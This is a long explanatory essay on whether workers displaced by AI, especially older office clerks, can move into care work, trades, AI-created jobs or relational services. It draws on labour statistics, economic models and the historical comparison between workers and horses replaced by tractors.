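Electricians earn a third more than office support workers, and apprentices earn a wage while they learn. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians* projects only 75,900 additional jobs by 2035, one for every ten that offices are expected to lose. Retirements and job changes raise the number of openings to about 72,700 a year. A clerk who started an apprenticeship at 58 would be at least 62 when she finished, and the job involves kneeling in cramped spaces and carrying parts that weigh up to 50 pounds. Women hold seven in ten office support jobs but very few electrician jobs.

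Practical nursing may be a more realistic step up. Licensed practical nurses, who provide basic medical care, earned a median of $62,340 in 2024 and usually need a certificate rather than a degree. Medical assistants need a certificate too, and their work is closer to a receptionist's because it combines scheduling with tasks such as taking vital signs. But they earned only $44,200, and scheduling is the part of their job that AI can most easily take over.

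None of these projections can show whether there will be enough work for everyone. The Bureau assumes full employment in 2035, so in its projections jobs lost in one occupation have to reappear in another. It also assumes that technology advances at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster. The projections are more useful for comparing occupations. For example, an ageing population will need more help with washing and dressing whether or not AI takes over office work.

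More applicants could also make the pay worse. If a hundred thousand former clerks apply for jobs as aides, employers have less reason to raise wages. Public programmes pay for much of this care in the United States, so the number of jobs depends on government budgets as well as on how many people need help.

### Why robots are behind language models

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could do well on intelligence tests and at checkers but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that animals have been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People see and move without noticing the work their brains do, and they find algebra hard because they did not evolve to do it. So how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard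 it is for a machine.

Physical skill also leaves a much less detailed record for machines to learn from than office work does. A video can show an aide helping a man out of bed, but it doesn't show how hard she pulls or how she feels his weight shift when his knee gives way.

Robots could learn from their own attempts instead, but physical practice is slow. If each attempt at lifting takes a minute, one robot would need almost two years of nonstop practice to make a million attempts. A thousand robots sharing what they learn would need about 17 hours. Simulated practice is faster and has worked well for walking, but soft bodies, wet skin and loose clothing are hard to simulate accurately.

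Physical mistakes are also harder to fix. A shop can correct a wrong refund the next day, but a robot that drops a patient may break her hip. A failure rate of one in 100 would be unacceptable in a nursing home, even though it would be an impressive result in a laboratory.

By late 2025, general-purpose robots had started doing paid work, mostly in factories and warehouses. The American company Figure reported that its human-shaped robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts during 11 months at a BMW plant. Another company, 1X, began taking orders for a $20,000 home robot, but planned to have people remotely guide it through chores it hadn't learned. A third, Physical Intelligence, showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in its training data. It still made mistakes, but it could cope with unfamiliar rooms, long one of the main obstacles to household robots.

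The price of robots is unlikely to protect these jobs for long. A $20,000 robot that worked 2,000 hours a year for three years would cost about $3.30 an hour before repairs and electricity, while the median care aide earns $16.78 an hour. Aides' jobs therefore depend mainly on the tasks robots can't yet do.

Robots will probably be able to do some parts of a trade well before others. For example, wiring a new building is often simpler than repairing the wiring in an old one, where an electrician has to find the fault and then reach it. AI could also change the trades without robots, by using a phone camera to guide a less skilled worker through a repair. That would make the trades easier to enter but could lower the pay.

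AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date soon after 2100 for the full automation of labour, as the economist Philip Trammell reports in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). They answered before most of the recent progress, so full automation may well come sooner. The uncertainty matters most to young people, because a 20-year-old apprentice electrician needs the trade to last more than forty years, while a 55-year-old who becomes an aide needs the job to last about ten.

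### Into work that AI creates

Some of the new work comes from building and powering AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting to grow by 120,400 jobs by 2035. It also expects the number of data scientists to grow by 34.6 percent, though most of those jobs will go to people with degrees. Solar installers and wind turbine technicians are among the five fastest-growing occupations, partly because data centres need so much electricity, but together they will add fewer than 15,000 jobs.

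Other new tasks exist because AI makes mistakes. People compare AI answers to help train models, write test cases, check AI-written reports and take over when a customer's problem is too difficult for the software. In 2023 companies advertised for "prompt engineers" to work out how to phrase requests to language models, but newer models need much less careful phrasing. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects jobs in prompting and monitoring AI to be transitional.

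The need for checking can shrink quickly. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 requests a day and its software passes 200 of them to people. If a better model passes on only 50, the shop needs a quarter as many people for the same number of requests.

Earlier machines usually couldn't do the new work they created. A power loom couldn't repair other looms, and a telephone exchange couldn't sell telephones. But a language model can often attempt a new office task as soon as somebody describes it. If a displaced clerk needs a year to learn the task, and a model can do it reliably two years after she starts training, her training gives her one year of work.

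There will be exceptions. A new problem has no past examples for a model to learn from, so people may have to solve the first few hundred cases. Some tasks need a person by definition, such as taking legal responsibility for a decision. Imas suggests that firms may employ people to certify that a human made something. It isn't clear that there will be many such jobs. The long history of new job titles isn't enough to tell, because it comes from a period when people could do most new mental tasks better than any machine.

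### Work in which customers want a person

Imas is more hopeful about what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for the human element. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, crafts and live performance. These industries already employ nearly 50 million Americans. He expects people to spend more of their income on this kind of work as automation makes other goods cheap.

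Part of his evidence is that richer households already spend more on such services. As countries grew richer, spending also moved from farm products to factory goods and then to services. According to Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, one study attributes more than three quarters of this shift to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices.

Imas also cites experiments on exclusivity. Participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that other people couldn't buy an identical one. They chose anonymously, so they couldn't have been trying to impress anyone. In a comparison of artworks, exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44 percent and of AI-made art by 21 percent.

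This result measures the extra value of exclusivity, not how much more people would pay for a human teacher or waiter. It also depends on buyers knowing who made the picture. In a separate study described by Columbia Business School, participants generally couldn't tell human art from AI art, even when they felt sure they could. Sellers would therefore need labels that buyers trust. This is less of a problem for nurses and teachers because customers meet them in person.

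Trammell accepts that a preference for people could keep the labour share high. In his simplest example, a person's satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − *e*^(−*K*)) + (1 − *e*^(−*L*))

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human work the person buys. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the one before, and in a market the price of a good reflects what the last unit adds. The table keeps human work fixed at one unit while machine-made goods become more plentiful.

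| Machine-made goods (*K*) | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human work | Share of spending that goes to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Once people have ten of everything, they get almost no value from another machine-made item and spend nearly all their money on concerts, lessons and other work done by people.

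Trammell nevertheless thinks the share will probably fall in the long run, partly because other things will also stay scarce, such as natural beaches and patented products. Rivals may also keep spending on weapons or lawsuits, because success depends on having more than the other side. Mining alone makes up 1.2 percent of the American economy, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent.

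Using human services also takes time that people could spend on something else. If machine-made entertainment becomes good enough, people may turn down a play even when the ticket is free. Trammell similarly argues that passengers who prefer a driverless car won't switch to a human driver just because the ride is free.

The third reason is that machines will keep inventing new products. The formula above assumes a fixed set of products, so people get tired of them. Trammell compares human work to the original Coca-Cola, which made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth today. Its maker could limit supply and had loyal customers, but competitors kept introducing other drinks.

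Finally, rich people can compete for status without hiring others, by owning companies or sports teams or by having the most money. Over time, more of the world's wealth may belong to people who prefer to invest it.

Imas replies that he claims only that the industries people move into can still be large, even if the labour share falls. He also argues that factory goods replaced craftsmen when most households were too poor to pay extra for handmade things, so the decline of crafts is weak evidence of what richer buyers will want. In a comment on the essay, Trammell objected that the rich already spent more on human-made goods in the Dark Ages. He argued that people are now hundreds of times richer and still spend almost nothing on human performers, largely because inventors gave them other things to buy.

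Imas's account is more useful for someone who loses an office job in the next decade. Schools, hospitals and restaurants employ tens of millions of people, and most of that work will need people for some time, whatever customers prefer. But this also weakens his figure of 50 million. Hospitals employ nurses mainly because no machine can do the whole job, so the figure doesn't measure how many nurses patients would insist on if a machine could do it.

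Over a longer period, Trammell's points about time and new products are hard to answer. His comparison with Coca-Cola works better for services where the person is only one feature, such as a taxi ride, than for those people want mainly because a person provides them. People still watch human chess players decades after computers overtook them, and many parents will want a person to look after their baby. But very few people make a living from chess, so a preference for humans can last without creating many jobs.

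The number of relational jobs also depends on how income is distributed. Someone who spent all 16 waking hours of every day with one paid companion at a time would provide 2.8 full-time jobs (112 hours a week divided by 40). If most income went to one percent of the population, their one-to-one companions would make up less than three percent of the population. Rich customers can also hire people to cook or sew for them without being present, but a large relational sector is much more likely if ordinary households can afford its services. Many current relational jobs also pay badly. Childcare workers earned a median of $32,050 in 2024, even less than care aides.

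### Who can afford to move

Two workers with the same exposure to AI can have very different chances of finding another good job. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scores American occupations on four factors that affect how well people recover from losing a job: savings, age, the density of the local job market, and skills needed in other occupations that are growing.

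Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as software development, finance and law. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt, and 86 percent of them are women. This group includes about 2.5 million office clerks, 1.7 million secretaries and 965,000 receptionists. Its size is uncertain, as another version of the research, *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, covers fewer occupations and counts only 3.3 million. The general pattern is the same in both versions.

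Displaced workers' chances of finding a new job depend on their age and where they live. After the 2007–2009 recession, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44. The most vulnerable workers are concentrated in university towns and small state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Carson City in Nevada. If a university automates its offices, many of its clerks will be looking for work in the same small town at once.

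Suppose a clerk and a lawyer both lose their jobs because AI can do half of their tasks. The clerk has $6,000 in savings and spends $3,000 a month, so without other income she has two months to find work and may have to accept the first job she is offered. The lawyer has $90,000 and spends $7,500 a month, so she has a year and can turn down a poor offer or take a course. She can also apply for jobs the clerk might want, such as office manager, without facing competition from the clerk for legal jobs. Displaced professionals may therefore end up competing with clerks for the jobs that remain.

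The lawyer's advantage could be smaller than the index suggests if AI affects many professions at once. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from local job losses, when related occupations were still hiring. The skills score also relies on official growth projections, which assume that technology advances at its usual pace. A lawyer whose skills suit a job in finance or management gains little from them if those employers are cutting staff too, though her savings would still help until they ran out.

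In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion about less skilled workers. They built a model in which people have five kinds of skill and choose occupations by weighing current pay against what they will learn on the job. The model includes a penalty for changing occupation. They estimated the model from a survey that has followed the same group of Americans since 1979, and used language models to rate how AI can affect each task.

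In this model, AI can automate a task, make everyone faster at it, or simplify it so that it requires less skill. Suppose an analyst can write a report in 10 hours and a clerk needs 30. If AI makes both twice as fast, the times fall to 5 and 15 hours, and the analyst is still three times as productive. If AI simplifies the task, the times might fall to 5 and 6 hours, and an employer might hire the clerk at slightly lower pay than the analyst's.

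Althoff and Reichardt estimate that moderate AI progress would raise average wages by 28 percent. The ratio of 90th-percentile wages to 10th-percentile wages would fall by 24 percent, mainly because of simplification. Clerical occupations would shrink considerably, while construction and manufacturing would become more important. The occupations that gain the most workers would often be those whose relative pay falls the most, because easier jobs attract more applicants. Autor and Thompson found this pattern among inventory clerks.

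These gains depend heavily on who uses AI. Less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it, and when the model includes the cost of adoption, the rise in average wages shrinks from 28 to 0.3 percent. Inequality still falls, by 15 percent. The model also assumes that wages adjust until everyone looking for work can find it, so it can't show a clerk spending a year unemployed. And if AI can write the report on its own, simplifying the task helps neither the clerk nor the analyst.

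Althoff and Reichardt's results are less favourable to lawyers than the adaptability index. In their model, verbal skills lose the most value, while manual and mathematical skills keep much of theirs, and law is among the degrees that become less valuable. The index counts savings, which help today's lawyers through a period without work, whereas the model estimates the value of verbal skills, which affects what lawyers earn for the rest of their careers. A 30-year-old clerk might eventually benefit from AI that makes better jobs easier to learn, but a 58-year-old clerk in a small town has less time for that to happen. In the model, gains vary most among older workers, depending on whether their existing skills are still in demand.

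## The comparison with horses

A displaced clerk can move into care work, a trade or a new kind of office job only while people do that work better or more cheaply than machines. Horses were once in a similar position. Canals and railways changed the work horses did without reducing the need for them, but once engines could pull ploughs and power road vehicles, horses had almost no work left. Whether the same could happen to people depends on what people have that horses lacked.

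### Leontief's argument

Wassily Leontief, the 1973 Nobel laureate in economics, set out the comparison in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus reproduces. In his account, engines took over heavy labour, but people had to control ever more complicated machinery, so mental ability became more valuable. Employers competed for it, and real wages rose for two centuries. Leontief thought that computers replace mental work as engines replaced muscle, and that the same competition would then push down both wages and workers' share of national income.

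The usual answer was that a worker displaced in one industry would find a job in another, perhaps after retraining. Leontief thought this was no more certain than horses finding other productive work after being displaced from farming and transport. Employers look for the cheapest way to produce things, which need not include any particular worker or animal.

Accepting lower pay helps workers only for a while. Farmers could have put off buying tractors by giving their horses fewer oats, Leontief wrote, but tractors kept improving and horses need some food to live. Wages have a floor too. Suppose a support agent costs $24 an hour and handles six requests an hour, or $4 each, while software costs $3 a request. If she accepts a pay cut of more than a third, to $15 an hour, her cost per request falls to $2.50, less than the software. But if the price of the software falls by 30 percent a year,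 it also reaches $2.50 after about six months.

Leontief also expected that growth in services would eventually stop replacing the jobs lost to automation. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on services, which creates jobs even while computers remove others. He argued that this shift must slow once services make up 60, 70 or 90 percent of output, whereas automation within services can continue. About two thirds of American consumer spending already goes to services, according to Albrecht, so that share can grow by at most half. People can still move their spending from one service to another, such as from banking to nursing, so reaching this limit would not by itself prevent displaced workers from finding new jobs.

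So far, Leontief's forecast has been wrong. In 1982 he saw unemployment rising from one business cycle to the next, according to the blog Conversable Economist. The American unemployment rate passed 10 percent that September, but it has since spent long periods at 5.5 percent or lower and was 4.0 percent in November 2026.

Leontief wrote that a machine could in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and then drew conclusions about human labour in general. Much mental work was beyond the rule-based computers of 1983, but language models can now do a lot of it. Four decades of failed predictions are therefore weaker evidence against his argument than they were before these models existed.

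### From canals to tractors

Better transport once meant more work for horses. A horse could tow about fifty times as much on a canal as it could pull in a cart, so a given load needed far fewer horses. But cheap transport encouraged people to send more goods (the scale effect again), and England's horse population did not fall during the canal age.

Railways were a more direct threat. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, shortly before the railway opened, and only one was left by 1833. Trains couldn't deliver to the door, though, so passengers and freight still needed horses to get to and from the station. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, according to the historian F. M. L. Thompson.

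The US horse population grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, by Albrecht's figures. An optimist in 1900 could have pointed to decades of steam power and concluded that machines create more work for horses than they destroy. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), imagine this optimist accusing everyone else of a "lump of equine labor fallacy". The phrase plays on the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do.

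Petrol engines were different because cars, lorries and tractors together could do nearly everything horses did. Tractors still took decades to replace horses on farms. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) describes the first petrol tractors as huge machines that could plough but couldn't work between rows of growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 could do both. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced in 1932, made tractors better at hauling, a job farmers had left to horses. Even so, in 1940 about 53 percent of farms had horses or mules and no tractor, while fewer than 5 percent had a tractor and no animals.

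Accounts conflict on how fast the horses disappeared. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a 2025 essay that 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Others put the fall from the peak at 70 percent by 1950 and 85 percent by 1960. Olmstead and Rhode's figures, which come largely from the farm census, support the slower decline.

| What is measured (US) | Period | Fall |
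|---|---|---|
| Pulling power of farm animals | 1930–1950 | 53% |
| Pulling power of farm animals | 1920–1950 | 63% |
| Pulling power of farm animals | 1920–1960 | 86% |
| Number of horses and mules on farms | 1918–1960 | about 89% |
| Number of horses off farms | 1910–1925 | 89% |

Jones's figure of 90 percent is about right for the four decades after the peak, but the animals' pulling power fell by roughly half in the twenty years he names. The 70 percent figure for 1950 is plausible as a count of animals, since such counts include foals too young to pull.

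The total number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, but the number old enough to work (three years and over) kept rising until 1923. Farmers evidently began breeding fewer foals before they had fewer animals at work, much as employers in AI-exposed jobs have hired fewer beginners while keeping their experienced staff.

By then, growing demand no longer helped horses. Between 1910 and 1960, the total pulling power of animals and tractors on American farms rose more than four and a half times, and tractors supplied all of the increase. Brynjolfsson and McAfee conclude more generally that unlimited human wants don't guarantee jobs. People wanted far more transport in 1960 than in 1900, but horses provided almost none of it.

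Tractors displaced people as well. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving at least 3.44 billion hours of farm work a year, the work of about 1.7 million people. That accounts for more than a quarter of the fall in farm employment since 1910. Most of these workers, or their children, found other jobs because, unlike horses, they could learn factory and office work that the machines of the time couldn't do.

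### Steady progress and sudden replacement

Jones used the comparison with horses to argue that steady technical progress can end in sudden replacement. Engines improved gradually for about two centuries with little effect on the number of horses, then replaced them within a generation.

A gradual fall in the cost of machines can lead to a sudden switch away from horses, because buyers compare costs. Suppose it costs $2 to plough an acre with horses and $4 with a tractor, and the tractor's cost falls by 5 percent a year. For 13 years, a farmer who just wants the cheapest ploughing keeps using horses. After 14 years the tractor is cheaper, and every farmer with the same costs has reason to switch at once.

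The argument works best when many buyers need the same thing done. Town haulage came close to that, so it would have been a better example for Jones than the farm. The number of horses off farms fell 82 percent in five years, from 2.13 million in 1920 to 380,000 in 1925. Farms, by contrast, differed in size and crops, and many farmers had trouble borrowing money for a tractor. A farm horse also did several jobs, which tractors took over one at a time. The switch therefore made sense in different years for different farms and tasks.

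However, counting surviving horses makes the change look slower than it was. A farmer who had already paid for a healthy team might keep it for years, even if he would never buy another. Olmstead and Rhode treat the tractor's spread as a problem of replacing old equipment, and on this view farmers turned to tractors much faster than historians had thought.

Falling prices also made the shift from horses to tractors harder to see. Tractors reduced demand for horses and feed, so horses became cheaper to buy and keep. This helps explain why many earlier studies had found little difference in cost between horses and tractors. Similarly, if clerks' pay fell as AI improved, economists might keep finding that a clerk cost about as much as the software until employers stopped hiring clerks.

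Office work has something in common with the work horses did both in towns and on farms. A developer can give every customer an improved language model on the same day, whereas it took until 1960 to get 4.5 million tractors onto American farms. But companies have different computer systems and legal duties, and most office jobs combine several tasks. Sudden job losses are plausible in particular occupations, especially those where one kind of request makes up most of the work, but less likely across all office work.

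### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Some economists think the law of comparative advantage rules out the horse's fate for people. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, call it "nonsensical" to suggest that machines will have both an absolute and a comparative advantage in everything. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task when it gives up less of other output to do it than another producer would. No producer can have one in every task, so their logic is right. They conclude that the law "strongly suggests that most workers will still have useful tasks to perform".

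On a hypothetical farm, a horse can plough one acre or haul five ton-miles in a day (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles, so it is better at both. But using the horse to plough an acre gives up five ton-miles of haulage, while using the tractor gives up ten, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing.

The farmer has three acres to plough each day and hires out any spare capacity for haulage.

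| | Who ploughs | Haulage left to hire out |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor alone | Tractor, 3 acres (60% of its day) | 20 ton-miles |
| Tractor and horse | Tractor, 2 acres (40% of its day); horse, 1 acre | 30 ton-miles |

The horse therefore adds ten ton-miles a day. If haulage pays 20 cents a ton-mile, the horse is worth $2 a day, and a farmer who spends $1.50 a day on its upkeep will keep it. If competition from lorries cuts the price to 10 cents, the horse is worth $1 a day and the farmer will sell it, even though its comparative advantage in ploughing has not changed.

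The cost of a tractor limits what a farmer will pay for a horse's work. A tractor covers an acre in a fifth of a day, and a horse takes a full day. If the tractor costs $10 a day, no farmer will pay more than $2 for a day of the horse's work. An office worker faces the same limit on any task where customers don't care who does it. If software can handle a refund for two cents and she can handle six refunds an hour, she can't charge more than 12 cents an hour for that task.

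Comparative advantage would support much better pay if machines stayed scarce. Suppose the world had only enough computer chips for the most valuable work, such as designing drugs. Computing time would be expensive, and a shop would find it cheaper to pay people to answer its customers. This could well happen for a time, but high prices give companies a reason to build more chips and data centres. Farmers had about a million tractors in 1929 and more than four times as many by 1960.

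In Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015), the economist Brad DeLong replied to Mokyr and colleagues by rewriting their sentence about workers to be about horses, and pointed out that someone could have written the horse version a century earlier. DeLong thinks people did well from earlier machines because every loom, engine and assembly line needed something to steer it, and human brains were far better at this than anything else. AI threatens that particular advantage.

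*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes a similar point from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who notes that the law of comparative advantage never guaranteed that horses would stay out of the glue factory. Yudkowsky also points to land. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and in 1915 horses and mules took up 93 million acres. A farmer who sold the horse could grow food for people on that land. Workers also need land and energy, and AI companies are already competing for both.

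Cheaper goods can lower the cost of upkeep, and DeLong hopes that machines will cut the price of goods faster than they cut the value of work. Cheaper goods weren't enough for horses. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but feed was only part of the cost of keeping a horse, and American farmers still spent 792 million hours looking after horses and mules in 1944. Workers could also struggle to cover their living costs if AI made clothes and entertainment very cheap but barely lowered rent.

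Mokyr and colleagues are also optimistic because they expect new products and occupations that nobody can yet imagine. They note that people who worry about automation usually look only at existing jobs. But they also think governments may have to top up some workers' wages through redistribution and provide food, housing and health care. They claim that most people will have useful tasks, but not that those tasks will pay enough to live on.

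### When better machines lower wages

People can use better tools, which might keep their wages up even while machines improve. A simple model shows what this requires. It has two ways of making the same goods, one with people and one without:

*Y* = *A*ₕ × *K*ₕ^(1−*s*) × *L*^*s* + *A*ᵣ × *K*ᵣ

*Y* is total output and *L* is the number of workers. *K*ₕ is the capital people work with, such as desks, vehicles and software, and *K*ᵣ is the capital that works without them. *A*ₕ and *A*ᵣ measure how productive each method is. *s*, between 0 and 1, is the workers' share of the output from the human method.

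Owners can move capital freely between the two methods, so they do so until an extra dollar earns the same in either:

(1 − *s*) × *A*ₕ × (*L*/*K*ₕ)^*s* = *A*ᵣ

Rearranging this gives the amount of capital each worker has to work with:

*K*ₕ/*L* = ((1 − *s*) × *A*ₕ/*A*ᵣ)^(1/*s*)

In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is *s* × *A*ₕ × (*K*ₕ/*L*)^(1−*s*). Putting the previous line into this shows that the wage is proportional to

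*A*ₕ × (*A*ₕ/*A*ᵣ)^((1−*s*)/*s*)

A rise in *A*ᵣ therefore lowers wages, even though it makes nobody worse at their job. When automated production becomes more profitable, owners invest in it instead of in equipment for workers. Each worker then has less equipment and produces less. If *s* is two thirds, doubling *A*ᵣ while *A*ₕ stays the same cuts equipment per worker by 65 percent and wages by 29 percent.

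With *s* at two thirds, wages grow by roughly 1.5 times the growth rate of *A*ₕ minus half the growth rate of *A*ᵣ.

| Yearly growth of *A*ₕ (people with tools) | Yearly growth of *A*ᵣ (machines alone) | Yearly change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | +1.5% |
| 2% | 6% | 0 |
| 2% | 10% | about −2% |
| 4% | 10% | about +1% |

Wages hold steady if *A*ₕ grows a third as fast as *A*ᵣ, so people can fall further behind the machines without losing pay, as long as their tools keep improving. If *A*ₕ grows by 2 percent a year and *A*ᵣ by 10 percent, wages halve in 35 to 40 years, while total output grows faster than ever.

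The result depends heavily on the assumption that machines alone can make everything people make. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI and human labour as closer or more distant substitutes, depending on the elasticity of substitution. This is roughly the percentage by which firms shift from people to AI when AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to people. More AI reduces labour's share of income if the elasticity is above 1, but it reduces wages only if the elasticity is above 1/*α*, where *α* is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery.

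If *α* is one third, the threshold for wages is 3. Between 1 and 3, more AI raises pay but shrinks workers' share of income. A chatbot that drafts replies for a human agent to correct may be in that range. A chatbot that handles the whole request is a much closer substitute for the worker, so moving from drafting replies to handling requests could make AI lower pay instead of raising it.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) considers what happens to labour income as machines come close to being able to do every task. Labour income shrinks as fewer tasks need a person, but it grows as tools make people more productive in their remaining tasks and as the rest of the economy changes. If the share of tasks that need a person falls by 10 percent a year, the other two effects together have to add about 10 percent a year to keep labour income from falling. Wages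 therefore need not collapse even near full automation, but the tools have to improve faster when people's tasks disappear faster.

### Does every purchase have to lose its human labour?

Albrecht, the chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, thinks people who compare workers with horses underestimate what it would take for demand for labour to collapse. Demand would reach zero only if nothing people bought involved human work at any point in its supply chain, including whatever they bought with the money AI saved them. A cup of coffee, for example, involves a barista, a roaster, a lorry driver, a farmer and the people who built the lorry.

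Albrecht makes a deliberately pessimistic calculation. Suppose AI does almost all the work behind 85 percent of spending, and the other 15 percent goes to things like surgery, elder care, skilled trades and live performance, where human labour makes up at least 30 percent of the value. Workers would then still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent, of all income.

Zero is the wrong threshold for Albrecht's definition, however, because demand for horses never fell that far. The United States still had 5.3 million horses in 1999, almost all of them for recreation. A worker needs a job that pays more than her upkeep costs, and a small positive share of income doesn't guarantee that.

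We can also infer little about pay from the calculation until we know how fast the economy grows. Suppose workers now receive 60 out of a total income of 100. Total income would have to grow more than thirteenfold for 4.5 percent of it to equal 60. That would take 27 years at 10 percent growth a year and 88 years at 3 percent. If the labour share fell to 4.5 percent sooner than that, workers as a group would earn less than they do today. Albrecht is right that a falling labour share is not the same as falling demand for labour, but the economy could need enormous growth for the share to fall this far without reducing workers' total pay.

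The 15 and 30 percent are also assumptions. With 5 and 20 percent instead, workers would get 1 percent of income. Which numbers are realistic depends mainly on how much customers keep paying for human work, which Imas and Trammell disagree about.

Albrecht's best evidence is that the American industries buying the most software relative to their size pay workers 67 percent of their value added, while those buying the least pay 55 percent. Decades of computers have evidently not driven people out of the industries that are the heaviest buyers. But most of that software could follow only explicit rules, so these figures are weak evidence about the effects of language models.

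### What people have that horses did not

In *What About The Horses?*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) responds to several critics who had raised the comparison against an earlier essay. Some of them accepted that human labour would keep some value but thought it might be worth less than the cost of staying alive. Tabarrok gives three reasons to expect better. Engines were near-perfect substitutes for horses, whereas AI is an imperfect substitute for people. Unlike horses, people can use new technology and capital. People also own the AI and will spend some of its profits on things that people make.

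The first two differences would protect wages directly, but they are differences of degree. Early tractors were also imperfect substitutes for horses until manufacturers built ones that could drive between crop rows. Technology such as canals also made horses more productive for centuries. In the wage model, better tools protect people only if the tools improve fast enough.

Similarly, retraining protects wages only while machines can't do the new job. If a receptionist becomes a practical nurse and machines can later do that job too, she has to retrain again, and each time she has fewer working years left to earn back the cost.

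A preference for human company could protect some wages even if machines became better at everything else. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this the strongest reason why human labour won't disappear soon. Their argument also relied on abilities that machines lacked in 2015, and they expected people to keep many of these advantages for at least a decade. The physical advantages have lasted better than the mental ones. Of their examples, clearing a restaurant table is still hard for robots, but language models now have common sense and can plan to a considerable degree.

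Owning capital protects people's income but not their wages. Leontief, quoted in Conversable Economist, gave the example of a prosperous Iowa farm. Around 1930 the family worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses and lived mostly on what amounted to wages. By 1982 machines did most of the work. The family's labour was probably worth little more than before, and perhaps less, but the family lived much better on the income from its land and equipment.

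That family was lucky to still have a farm, since about 90 percent of its neighbours had left farming, as Conversable Economist points out. Office workers rarely own the machines that replace them. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population has generally owned little more than 5 percent of its wealth. They suggest spreading ownership more widely, citing Alaska, where a state fund built from oil revenue pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend. The 2014 dividend was $1,884, less than three weeks' pay for an American care aide today.

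People are also customers, but that protects neither their wages nor their incomes unless something else gives them money to spend. A single firm gains little by employing people so that they can shop elsewhere. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes how firms could suffer too. If most people have no money and the owners of AI already have everything they want, firms cut production and investment, and the economy shrinks. But the owners may also find other things to want, such as more data centres or trips into space, in which case production could continue without ordinary customers.

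The vote is one way to do that. Horses could not vote, and Leontief joked in 1983 that Congress could have kept 20 million unemployed horses at pasture by calling it necessary for national defence. He never thought that people had to share the horses' fate, and had written in 1979 that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and that in a democracy they can vote. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief proposed sharing out the remaining work through shorter hours and supplementing wages with public payments. The average working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, then stopped falling.

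Public payments of this kind protect income rather than wages. In the 1983 chapter, Leontief warned against raising hourly pay to offset shorter hours, since that would give employers another reason to buy machines. Voters can also try to protect wages directly by reserving certain work for people or restricting the machines. Licensing rules already do this for some doctors and lawyers. Leontief opposed a general preference for methods that use more labour because it would slow technical progress, and it would be hard to maintain if other countries produced the same things more cheaply.

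Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can revolt if voting gets them nothing, which horses never did. Governments therefore have reasons to share the gains from AI with people, while farmers had no such reasons to share their gains with horses. A payment large enough to live on would keep the 58-year-old clerk out of poverty, but it would not make employers more willing to hire her.
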